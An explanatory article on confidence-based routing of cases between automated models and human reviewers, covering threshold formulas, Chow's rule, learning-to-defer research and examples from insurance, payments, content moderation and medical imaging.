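# Confidence-based routing of cases between automated handling and human review

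## How confidence-based routing works

Confidence-based routing divides cases between a computer model and people. The model gives each case a score, software decides the cases whose scores are clear enough, and human reviewers decide the rest. Social networks use the method for posts that may break their rules, payment companies for card transactions, and insurers for claims. It is useful where cases arrive faster than any staff could review them. YouTube, for example, receives hundreds of hours of new video every minute. People disagree about how clear a score must be before software decides a case, and about who notices when the software decides wrongly.

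### From score to outcome

Suppose a customer files an insurance claim for a stolen bicycle. A fraud model uses what the insurer knows (the sum, the age of the policy, any earlier claims) to produce a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is meant to express how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. Separate software then compares this score with a routing threshold, the score at which a case switches between automatic handling and human review. If the insurer has set the threshold at 0.05 and the claim scores 0.02, the system pays the customer within seconds and no employee opens the file. If the claim scores 0.40, it goes into the review queue, where cases wait for a person's decision, and a claims handler might ask for the police report before paying.

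Some systems score the model's confidence in its own answer instead. The Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding*, a short guide from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, gives an example in which predictions above 95% confidence proceed automatically, those between 70% and 95% may get further checks or human review, and anything lower gets close oversight or a cautious default. When only two answers are possible, the two scales carry the same information. A fraud score of 0.02 amounts to 98% confidence that the claim is honest, and a fraud score near 0.5 amounts to about 50% confidence in either answer.

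The score and the threshold are separate, so an organisation can change one without the other. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this separation in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). One model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a review team. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). Under this policy change, the same scores from the same model would lead to fewer removals.

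The usual design uses two thresholds to divide cases into three zones. Muric and Minton (2026) formalize this design in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*. Here p is the probability that a case is bad. A false positive is a harmless case treated as bad, and a false negative is a bad case treated as harmless.

| Score p | Handling | Expected errors per case |
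|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Approve automatically | p false negatives |
| From the lower threshold up to the upper | Human review | None, if reviewers are always right |
| At or above the upper threshold | Reject automatically | 1 − p false positives |

With thresholds at 0.05 and 0.95, an insurer that automatically pays 10,000 claims scored 0.02 should expect 200 of them to be fraudulent. If it also automatically refuses 1,000 claims scored 0.97, it should expect 30 of those to be honest.

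These calculations depend on calibration, which means that scores match actual frequencies. For example, nine in ten cases scored 0.90 are bad. Calibration alone does not make a model useful. If one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that scores every claim at 0.01 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate fraudulent claims from legitimate ones. Muric and Minton assume calibrated scores and reviewers who never err, which is why the middle row of the table shows no errors. Both assumptions simplify the algebra, but neither is guaranteed to hold in practice.

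The number of cases sent to human review depends on how the scores are distributed as well as on where the thresholds are set. The authors' own software predicts whether two records refer to the same thing, and most of its scores are close to 0 or 1, so few cases go to reviewers. If a model's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95 would send 90% of cases to reviewers.

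Routing differs from a more familiar arrangement in which a model advises a person on every case. A doctor who sees a model's opinion beside each scan still reads every scan and can overrule the model on any of them. Under routing, people never see the cases that the software settles, which saves labour but means that even an excellent reviewer cannot correct mistakes in those cases. A system can also combine the two arrangements, with software choosing the cases for review and then advising the reviewer on them.

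### An insurer with 100,000 claims

A hypothetical insurer receives 100,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model scores each claim for likely fraud. The insurer immediately pays claims that score below a single threshold and sends the rest to human reviewers, so the software never rejects a claim. At this threshold, the model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

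| | Sent to people | Paid unseen | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The 94,150 claims paid without review are the automatically resolved cases. Their share of the total, about 94%, is the system's coverage. The 4,950 honest claims in the queue are the model's false positives. Reviewers can clear them, but this takes some work and causes the customer some delay. The 100 frauds among the automatically paid claims are the model's false negatives. Nobody reviews them before payment, so the insurer will not learn that there were 100 unless it checks some of the claims it has paid.

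In the table, prevalence, the share of bad cases in a stream, is 1% among all claims, about 15% in the review queue and about 0.1% among claims paid without review. A model that catches 90% of frauds can still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. At this insurer, about 85 of every 100 claims that reach a reviewer are honest.

The 90% and 5% figures describe the model at one threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more fraud but send reviewers more honest claims, and raising it would do the opposite. The better choice depends on the cost of each kind of error and the cost of a review.

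### Cheques and envelopes

Banks and post offices adopted this arrangement decades ago, with machines that read handwriting and print. In the 1990s banks considered an automatic cheque reader economically viable once it could read half of all cheques with an error rate below 1%, leaving the other half to human operators. Engineers called the cheques left to operators "rejects", which did not mean that the bank had refused them. One neural-network reader of 1998 attached a confidence value to its reading of each amount and passed the cheque to an operator if the value fell below a threshold. On 646 machine-printed business cheques it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and passed on 17%. An earlier system also misread 1% but passed on 31%, so the newer one nearly halved the number of cheques that people had to read.

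Whole addresses were harder to read than single digits. A 1989 network could read single zip-code digits with 1% error if it declined about 9% of them, but the sorting machines of the 1990s could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed (USPS, 2024). The US Postal Service sent images of the rest to remote encoding centres, where clerks read the addresses on a screen and typed them in. The first centre opened in 1994, there were 55 within three years, and their staff processed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind*. As of 2002, the software often supplied a partial reading with the image, so the clerk needed only a few keystrokes (USPS, *Postal Operations*).

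By 2024 the machines could read about 99% of addresses, and the one remaining centre had more than 730 employees and handled about 2.3 million images a day. That is about 840 million a year, less than a twentieth of the 1997 figure, though part of the fall happened because people wrote fewer letters by hand.

### Present uses

In content moderation, the bad case is a post that breaks a platform's rules. YouTube may let its systems decide alone when they have high confidence that a video breaks the rules, but says that in the majority of cases they only flag it, and a trained reviewer looks at it before any action is taken. At Meta, software handles the clear cases and people handle the unclear ones. Meta orders the review queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation, so a score can affect how soon a person looks as well as whether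 one looks at all. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes a phased move towards more automated enforcement. TikTok already relies heavily on it. According to Shopifreaks' newsletter item *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026), which summarises the company's transparency report, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. That percentage counts only removals and excludes posts that the systems let stand, so it is not coverage in the sense used above. It also can't be compared directly with YouTube's "majority", which refers to suspected violations rather than completed removals.

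Payment companies have to decide while the customer waits. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gives card payments a risk score from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* sets the default boundaries at 65 and above for elevated risk and 75 and above for high risk, though a score of 75 does not necessarily mean a 75% chance of fraud. By default, Stripe blocks high-risk payments and allows the rest. In its sample records, a payment scored 23 goes through, one scored 92 is blocked, and one scored 68 goes through but also enters the merchant's review queue. According to Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules*, payments marked for review continue to authorisation, and a merchant who later decides that one was fraudulent can refund it. Merchants can also send payments to review for reasons other than the score, such as any payment above $1,000 made with a prepaid card, or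 ask the cardholder for extra authentication instead of sending a doubtful case to a reviewer. They can try a new rule on 5% of matching payments before applying it to all. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control aimed at fraudulent disputes, for which merchants can choose their own blocking threshold and test it against their payments first.

Insurance claims move more slowly, and more of them reach a person. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells nearly all its policies through software, states in its 2025 annual report that its claims bot takes the first notice of a loss 96% of the time, and that roughly 55% of claims were automated at the end of that year. The imaginary insurer's 94% is high by comparison. Lemonade's bot passes on claims that raise concerns and claims it has no authority to settle, so even an ordinary claim may reach a person. The bot chooses the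 claims expert by specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. The staff software then alerts the expert to suspicious activity and, where possible, shows whether the policy covers the loss, so the expert receives advice as well as the claim. Lemonade lists the possibility that its algorithms may overpay claims as a risk for investors.

### Four views of the division of work

Organisations that use routing must decide which cases people should review, and there are four main views on this. One is that people should see only the cases the model is unsure about, because reviewing those corrects the most errors for the time spent. Another is that each case should go to whichever of the model or the reviewer is more likely to judge it correctly, since a case that is hard for the model may be just as hard for the reviewer. Advocates of much wider automation argue that models now judge well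 enough to replace most human review, with people setting the rules and checking the results. Others hold that a person should review every decision that harms someone, such as a refused claim or a closed account, however confident the model is.

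## The case for sending people only the uncertain cases

A review takes roughly the same time whether or not it changes the outcome. If fraud scores are calibrated, a claims handler who reviews 1,000 claims scored 0.40 will find about 400 frauds, while one who reviews claims scored 0.02 or 0.98 will mostly confirm the software's decisions. Supporters conclude that software should decide the cases with very low or very high scores and that people should review those in between, where the software is most likely to be wrong.

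*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can pass uncertain cases to people. An ordinary model always gives an answer, however uncertain. A model that can hand over its doubtful cases makes fewer mistakes on the ones it keeps, and people need to deal with only a small number. The survey distinguishes two reasons for doubt. The first is ambiguity, where good and bad cases look alike in the data. More training data may not help, because the fact that would separate them may be missing from the data. A claims handler can sometimes get that fact, for instance by asking for the police report. The second is novelty, where a case is unlike anything in the training data. The standard rule for choosing which cases to hand over deals with ambiguity, so a system may need a separate check for novelty.

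### Chow's rule

The rule comes from research on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated each reading as a decision under risk and gave weights to errors, to correct readings and to rejections, meaning characters that the machine declined to read. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, described a simple case in which every error costs the same, every rejection costs some smaller amount and a correct answer costs nothing. In that case the machine should hand over whenever the probability of its most likely answer is below

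1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, the rule sets the threshold at 95%. Acting on an answer with 97% confidence costs $6 on average (3% of $200), which is less than a review. At 90% confidence, the average cost rises to $20, so a review is cheaper.

Chow's rule picks the option with the lower expected loss for each case. Because the total loss is the sum over all cases, no other division of the cases has a lower expected total. A similar argument applies to an organisation with a fixed number of reviews. If it reviews a case with a 5% chance of error and leaves one with a 20% chance to the software, it can swap the two and expect fewer errors from the same number of reviews.

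Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that an organisation can use the rule without putting a price on a review. It can set a maximum error rate for the automated cases and automate as many as that allows, or set a minimum share of cases to automate and make as few errors as possible. Under each approach, the best procedure is to rank cases by the expected loss from acting on the model's answer and send those above a cut-off to a reviewer, with only the cut-off differing between approaches.

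*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a confidence threshold to set an accuracy target. If the confidence of JEV, an automated judge, reaches the threshold, its verdict stands. Otherwise a stronger model judges the item without seeing JEV's verdict. In a test on 4,850 items with the threshold at 0.9, JEV passed 23% to GPT-6. The combined system scored 90.2%, against 90.0% for GPT-6 alone, at about a third of the fee. Both judges were software, so the result may not carry over to human reviewers, but it fits what supporters of this view expect.

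The rule makes several assumptions, most obviously that the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody can know them exactly in practice, but the rule doesn't need exact values. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers, in which a review is counted as a fifth as bad as an error. The decision then depends only on whether the probability of one answer is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same result.

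Mistakes close to a threshold do matter. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a constant bias in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold by that amount. If a model overstates its confidence by five points, a threshold of 95% works like one of 90%. With the costs above, the software would handle some cases itself at an expected cost of almost $20 to save a $10 review.

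Chow's rule in its simple form also assumes that every error costs the same, that a review costs the same however long the queue is, and that the reviewer is always right. The last assumption is easy to relax. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior AI agent that can pass its work to a more reliable senior one. After finishing, the junior should escalate if its confidence is below the senior's reliability minus the ratio of escalation cost to error cost. If escalating costs 5% as much as an error, the threshold is 95% for a senior that is always right but 85% for one that is right 90% of the time, because a junior that is already 88% sure would gain little from the second senior's help.

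### Two thresholds when reviewers make mistakes

That formula uses a single error rate for the reviewer. But a claims handler can make two mistakes, paying a fraudulent claim or refusing an honest one, and these rarely do equal harm.

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent. Paying a fraudulent claim costs the insurer an amount A, refusing an honest one costs B, and a review costs r. Reviewers pay a share m of the fraudulent claims they see (their miss rate) and refuse a share f of the honest ones (their false-alarm rate). The insurer has three options for each claim.

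| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pay automatically | pA |
| Refuse automatically | (1 − p)B |
| Send to a reviewer | r + pmA + (1 − p)fB |

At the lower threshold, paying automatically costs exactly as much as a review. Setting the first and third rows equal and solving for p gives

lower threshold = (r + fB) / ((1 − m)A + fB)

At the upper threshold, refusing automatically costs as much as a review. The second and third rows give

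upper threshold = ((1 − f)B − r) / ((1 − f)B + mA)

If reviewers never err, m and f are zero, and the thresholds become r/A and 1 − r/B. If the two kinds of error also cost the same, they reduce to Chow's rule.

Suppose that paying a fraudulent claim costs $2,000, refusing an honest one costs $200 and reviewing a claim costs $10. Reviewers who make no mistakes should then see every claim with a fraud probability between 0.5% and 95%. If they miss 20% of frauds and refuse 5% of honest claims, that range shrinks to between 20/1,610 (about 1.2%) and 180/590 (about 30.5%).

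The lower threshold rises mainly because of false alarms. Nearly all claims near this threshold are honest, and a reviewer who refuses 5% of them costs the insurer an average of about $10 per claim in lost customers. The review itself costs another $10, so false alarms double the total cost of reviewing a claim. Each review also saves the insurer less on average, because the reviewer stops only 80% of the frauds.

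The upper threshold falls much further because reviewers miss some frauds. Automatically refusing a claim with a 50% fraud probability costs $100 on average, since half of such claims are honest. A perfect reviewer would settle it for $10. The fallible reviewer costs $215, made up of $10 for the review, $5 for honest customers refused and $200 for frauds paid. Even if reviewers never refused an honest claim, a 20% miss rate would lower the upper threshold to about 32%.

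This result is harsh on customers. Of 100 claims scored 0.31, about 69 are honest, yet under the formula the insurer refuses all of them without review, because paying a fraudulent claim costs it ten times as much as refusing an honest one. An insurer that never refuses claims automatically would use only the lower threshold and accept the extra cost of reviewing claims above the upper one.

Unequal costs also change which claims count as uncertain. Without reviewers, this insurer should pay claims scored below B/(A + B), or about 9%, and refuse those scored above it. The software's mistakes cost most at that threshold, about $182 a claim, compared with $100 for a claim scored 0.50. A review is therefore worth most on claims with an estimated 91% chance of being honest. Even the fallible reviewers are worth using there if a review costs less than about $136. Above that price, the insurer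 would do better to automate every claim.

To use these formulas, an insurer has to know how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) builds reviewer error into a similar cost formula. It proposes measuring how often reviewers accept sampled machine errors and how often they change correct answers, but it is a theoretical paper and reports no such measurements. The formulas above also assume that each error rate is the same for every claim in the band, though the rates may differ for the hardest claims.

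### Where more review stops paying

If an organisation reviews its most doubtful cases first, each extra review prevents fewer errors, on average, than the one before. Chow's 1970 paper quantified this. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve that plots errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a chance of error. This is because the next case sent to a reviewer is always one right at the threshold. When the threshold is a 40% chance of error, 100 more reviews prevent about 40 errors. At 5% they prevent about five, and at 1% about one. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, the organisation should stop at 5%.

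Muric and Minton start from a limit on how many cases people can review, instead of a price, and look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit. They simulated 10,000 cases at a time under three distributions of scores and tried 900 pairs of thresholds, 100 times each. The lower threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.50 and the upper from 0.50 to 0.99. For most comparisons they used F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of bad cases a system catches with the share of its positive decisions that are correct.

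When half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1, a system that sent 20% of cases to people could reach an F1 of about 0.93. Further review raised F1 by smaller and smaller amounts. The share of positive decisions that were correct rose steeply with a little review and soon levelled off, while the share of bad cases caught rose more gradually. A system with most of its scores near 0, as expected for fraud, needed more review to reach the same F1 than one with most of its scores near 1, partly because F1 doesn't count harmless cases that the system correctly lets through.

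Muric and Minton applied the method to their own record-matching software and calculated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of record pairs going to people. They had no correct answers for the pairs, so they based the calculation on the same two assumptions, that scores are calibrated and reviewers are perfect. The result therefore doesn't test either assumption.

A more basic problem is that the objective in Muric and Minton's main formula counts only the bad cases that the system or a reviewer identifies, so the upper threshold has no effect on it. The easiest way to maximise it is to treat every case as bad without any review, which for an insurer would mean refusing every claim. The simulations avoid this because they keep the upper threshold at 0.50 or above, and Muric and Minton suggest counting all correct decisions instead. With that objective, a limited review budget is best spent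 on the cases with scores closest to 0.5. With F1, the most useful cases to review can have lower scores, because the best single cut-off for F1 is never above 0.5.

The gains flatten in the simulations, but an organisation still has to decide where to stop by weighing a small improvement in F1 against an hour of a reviewer's time.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Critics object that nobody knows the costs that go into these formulas. An insurer can look up what a fraudulent claim cost, but it has to guess what a wrongly refused customer will do next. The harm from wrongly removing a post is harder to put a figure on, because it falls on the person who wrote the post and those who would have read it, and the platform may lose nothing. Franc and colleagues, who work with cost formulas themselves, note that the cost of handing over a case is hard to state when errors and reviews are measured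 in different units.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) priced a moderation error as the business a company would lose when dissatisfied customers left, and a review as the reviewer's time multiplied by an hourly rate. On this basis, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. Under Chow's rule, the software would then keep any case it has more than a 36% chance of getting right. If pricing the harm to users put an error at 20 times the cost of a review, the threshold would be 95%.

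The savings that Bachar and colleagues report also depend heavily on how costs are counted. They trained a second model to predict when a moderating model was wrong, and tested it on English texts moderated by GPT-4o mini. They report an expected cost of $38, down from $132 with the best simpler measure of confidence. These figures understate total spending because the formula not only charges for each error that gets through but also subtracts the cost of each error that reviewers catch. The published numbers imply that reviews and missed errors together cost about $123 with the new method, $219 with the simpler measure and $127 with no review. Better confidence scores saved a lot compared with worse ones, but even well-chosen reviews barely pay for themselves when a review costs nearly two-thirds as much as an error. Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with the severity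 of the content, the reviewer's expertise and the platform's tolerance for risk.

The usual reply to the objection is that an organisation's thresholds imply a price for errors even if it declines to name one. Suppose that reviewers are perfect and a review costs $10. An insurer that automatically pays every claim with a fraud score below 0.05 is behaving as though a missed fraud costs $200. If its accountants put the figure at $2,000, the threshold is ten times too high. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for calculating the costs that would justify a given pair of thresholds. Similarly, a platform that raises the confidence it requires for automatic removal from 90% to 99% is treating a wrongly removed post as ten times as costly, relative to a review, as before. Meta moved in this direction in January 2025, when it decided to require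 more confidence before removing posts.

When language models choose for themselves whether to ask a person, their choices also imply how much an error costs relative to a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions taken from real data, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or whether a lender would approve a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for cases of that kind, and asked it to act on its prediction or escalate. In the basic version, which didn't mention costs, GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53%. That threshold would make sense if an error cost about twice as much as a review. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, which implies a ratio of about eleven. For two other models, the estimated threshold was above 100%, which no ratio can justify.

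Stating the costs helped. With a prompt specifying that an error cost four times as much as escalating, and a larger allowance for reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. An organisation that leaves the ratio out of its instructions therefore relies on whatever ratio the model's choices imply.

The reply has limits, since a threshold can imply a cost for errors that nobody chose. If an insurer sets its threshold by how many cases its staff can review, a busy month pushes the threshold up, which lowers the implied cost of a missed fraud even though the actual cost hasn't fallen. A single threshold also treats every wrongly removed post as equally serious, whether it is a holiday photo or evidence of a crime. Methods that don't use costs still require judgement. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* replaces costs with caps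 on the share of cases that a system may hand over, and somebody has to choose the caps.

The choice can greatly change which cases go to people. If the insurer with fallible reviewers valued a wrongly refused customer at $2,000 instead of $200, it would send people the claims between about 6.5% and 82%, instead of those between 1.2% and 30.5%. When people disagree about such a figure, an analyst can report results for a range of values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does this for decisions about whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. For its main results, it treats wrongly taking a kidney out of the sequence as half as bad as wrongly keeping one in. It also evaluates seven preset ratios of the first harm to the second, from 0.1 to 9. As the ratio rises, the probability needed to keep a kidney in the sequence falls from 91% to 10%.

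## The case for sending each case to whoever judges it better

The cost formulas above used the same reviewer error rates for every claim. In practice, a claims handler judges some kinds of claim better than others, and may make mistakes on different claims than the model does. Routing by confidence alone doesn't account for this. It may send a person a low-confidence claim that they are even more likely than the model to get wrong. It may also let the model settle claims that it gets wrong fairly often and a person would almost always get right.

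Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims of each of four kinds and reviews every claim on which its model is less than 90% confident. The scores are calibrated, so the model is wrong on 8% of the claims where its confidence is 92%.

| Kind of claim | Model's error rate | Handlers' error rate | Who decides, by confidence | Who decides, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine theft with receipts | 2% | 4% | Model | Model |
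| Key facts in an attached letter | 8% | 1% | Model | Handler |
| Missing paperwork | 30% | 10% | Handler | Handler |
| Organised fraud across many policies | 30% | 40% | Handler | Model |

Both rules send 2,000 claims to handlers, but routing by confidence produces 600 wrong decisions and routing by comparison produces 430. Handlers who reviewed all 4,000 claims would make 550 mistakes, so this insurer would do better with no model than with confidence routing. Better calibration wouldn't help, because the scores are already accurate. They contain no information about the handlers, who can phone a customer about missing paperwork but see too few claims to spot an organised fraud.

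The insurer also has to allow for the price of a review, as in the rule for junior and senior agents above. If an error costs $200 and a review costs $10, a review is worth paying for only when the handlers are more than five percentage points more accurate than the model. They are seven points more accurate on claims with letters, so those claims should go to them.

### Ranking cases by the difference

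Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested this approach on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to look for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The task was to decide which patients needed a specialist. Many doctors had graded each test photograph separately, and a group had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade, which served as the right answer. The researchers trained one extra network to predict the model's errors and another to predict the doctors' errors. They ranked the photographs by the doctors' predicted error minus the model's, gave the top of the list to the model and left the rest to doctors.

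Doctors alone were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model alone about 4%. Under what Raghu and colleagues call optimal triage, the error rate fell to roughly 3.5%. Doctors were more reliable than the model on about 5% of the photographs, so triage produced fewer errors than automating everything, the option a comparison of the averages would have favoured.

Some of the improvement came from extra opinions. When the model took over part of the work, the doctors had time to give the remaining photographs several independent grades and decide by majority vote. The improvement also depends on the quality of the ranking. Ranking by the true error rates, which no working system would know, did much better than ranking by the predicted ones.

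Routing cases by the model's own uncertainty, with no estimate of the doctors' errors, still gave better results than doctors or the model alone. It picked out 35% of the photographs on which the model made no mistakes, compared with 44% for the two extra networks. On a second set of photographs with less reliable answers, the networks lost this advantage because one of three training runs placed two of the model's mistakes near the top of the list. Another weakness was that the networks estimated human error from how often doctors disagreed, so a photograph that every doctor misread in the same way would have looked easy.

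### Learning to defer

Raghu and colleagues trained a model first and divided the cases afterwards. Learning to defer means training a system to hand over a case when the person will probably do better on it, and in its full form the model and the deferral rule learn together. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, set out the idea. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad its answers are. An ordinary loss covers only the model's answers, while theirs covers whichever decision takes effect:

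total loss = sum over all cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss]

Here s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it keeps it. If the model's loss on a case would be 0.5 and the person's 0.9, the system should keep the case, however unsure the model is. Older methods in the tradition of Chow use a fixed penalty for each handover instead of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every case. As an example where the person's loss varies, they describe a skin-cancer model that does badly on melanomas without pigment but should still diagnose them if the doctor does even worse.

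The tests of the method used simulated decision-makers and records of criminal defendants and patients. One test made the decision-maker unreliable for one group by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients. The system learned to hand over more cases from the group the decision-maker judged reliably and fewer from the other, and it was more accurate than the fixed-penalty method at every rate of deferral. The simulated decision-maker had an unrealistic advantage, though. For the defendants, its input included whether each one had gone on to reoffend violently, which was part of the outcome being predicted.

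### Why training needs a substitute loss

An organisation wants to minimise the number of wrong decisions, but it is hard to train a model on that number directly. The number changes in jumps, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which adjustments would reduce it. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity chosen so that minimising it also leads to the right decisions.

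Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For each case the system divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer", and the option with the largest share wins. With q for these shares, the loss on one case is

−log q(right answer) − log q(defer)

where the second term counts only if the person got that case right. When the person was wrong, the system can reduce its loss only by learning the right answer. When the person was right, it has a reason to defer as well.

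For cases that look alike to the model, the average loss is smallest when the share given to each option is proportional to how often that option is right. Suppose 60% of a group of similar claims are fraudulent, 40% are honest, and handlers judge 80% correctly. Dividing each figure by their sum, 1.8, gives shares of 0.33 for fraud, 0.22 for honest and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest share, so the claims go to a handler. If handlers were right only half the time, the shares would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the model would decide. The rule is therefore to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

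This guarantee assumes a model flexible enough to learn any pattern. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers a loss with a different guarantee. If the model can represent an error-free division of the cases, training will find one. According to *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the earlier losses lack this second guarantee, and nobody had proved whether the 2023 loss had the first. Mozannar and Sontag thought it unclear which guarantee mattered more in practice.

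Training the model and the routing rule together helps most when data or model capacity is limited, because training can focus on the cases the model will keep. Mozannar and Sontag compared this joint method with training one model for the task and another to predict the person's accuracy, then choosing the more confident. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the joint method reached 70.1% accuracy and the separate models 62.3%. In a test based on real people's answers, the joint method reached 96.3%, the separate models 95.1%, and people alone 95.2%. But the joint method required more than twice as much human work in that test, handing over about 48% of the images compared with about 21% for the separate models.

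On 24,783 tweets, some of them hateful or offensive, the two methods performed almost equally well. With a simulated reviewer who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, they scored 92.9% and 92.4%. The model alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on both groups, the gap was 3 points. Combining the model with this reviewer by comparing confidence widened the gap to 44.9 points, and the researchers' joint method didn't reduce it significantly. An organisation that routes by accuracy can't assume that a fair reviewer will make the whole system fairer.

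The model's uncertainty can still be useful here. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added it to a learning-to-defer algorithm for diagnosing fluid around the lungs. The share of patients passed to doctors fell from 69% to 36% with no loss in F1.

### A deferral rule for a model that can't change

Many organisations buy their model and can't retrain it, but they can still train a separate deferral rule on its scores. CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, does this for medical images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and a version of the paper appeared in Nature Medicine in 2023.

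For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis. From these it estimates how often the clinician and the model are right at each score, separately for sick and healthy patients. The hospital chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician does better under that weighting. When there are few sick patients, many pairs of thresholds fit the past cases equally well, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. With large datasets, a plain search for the best thresholds gave nearly identical results.

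The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. In the simulation, CoDoC either accepted the model's answer or used the result of this whole process.

| | Cancers found | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
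| Two readers plus arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first CoDoC setting, readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, though the rounded percentages in the table imply about 20%. In an American test with a different model, CoDoC found as many cancers as a single radiologist, raised the share of healthy women correctly cleared from 84.5% to 90.9% and cut readings by 53%. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so detecting one more or one fewer would have changed the detection rate by about three points.

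For tuberculosis, CoDoC was tested on half of a set of chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, which five commercial systems and a group of radiologists had each read. It improved on three of the systems, correctly clearing 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis, but it didn't improve on the two strongest. The researchers then gave the deferral rule an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing up to ten separate bands of scores, and it still gained almost nothing. A deferral rule based on scores can't improve on a model that is at least as good as the radiologist at every score.

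Such a rule also can't separate cases that have the same score. In the insurer's table, the model is 70% confident both on claims with missing paperwork and on organised fraud. A score-based rule would do best by sending both kinds to handlers, along with the claims with letters, which would result in 3,000 reviews and 530 errors. A rule that used the other facts about each claim would result in 2,000 reviews and 430 errors. Madras and colleagues found the same limit when a version of their system that used only thresholds couldn't adjust to the decision-maker who was unreliable for one group.

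All of the CoDoC tests were retrospective. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (2023), Dvijotham and Cemgil state that the research used historic data and didn't take place in real clinical settings. The tests show what dividing past cases differently would have achieved if the readers' decisions had stayed the same.

Another medical system divides work similarly. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (severe liver scarring), while the model was better at detecting early scarring. Combining the two cut the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0%.

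### Letting people write the rule

People can also decide in advance which cases to trust a model with. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this on comment moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). A moderator searches for comments containing a certain word, looks at how the model labels them, and adds the word to a list if the labels seem reliable. The model can then act alone on comments that contain a listed word. Unlike CoDoC, this method routes comments by the words they contain, so it can treat two comments with the same score differently.

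Lai and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write such lists for two datasets. The model had trained on comments from the same source as the first dataset but not the second, where it performed much worse. On both, a larger share of the comments it flagged were toxic when it acted only under the workers' rules. On the first dataset, this combination also beat the usual practice of flagging every comment that contains a listed word. On the second, moderators would have done better with the word list alone.

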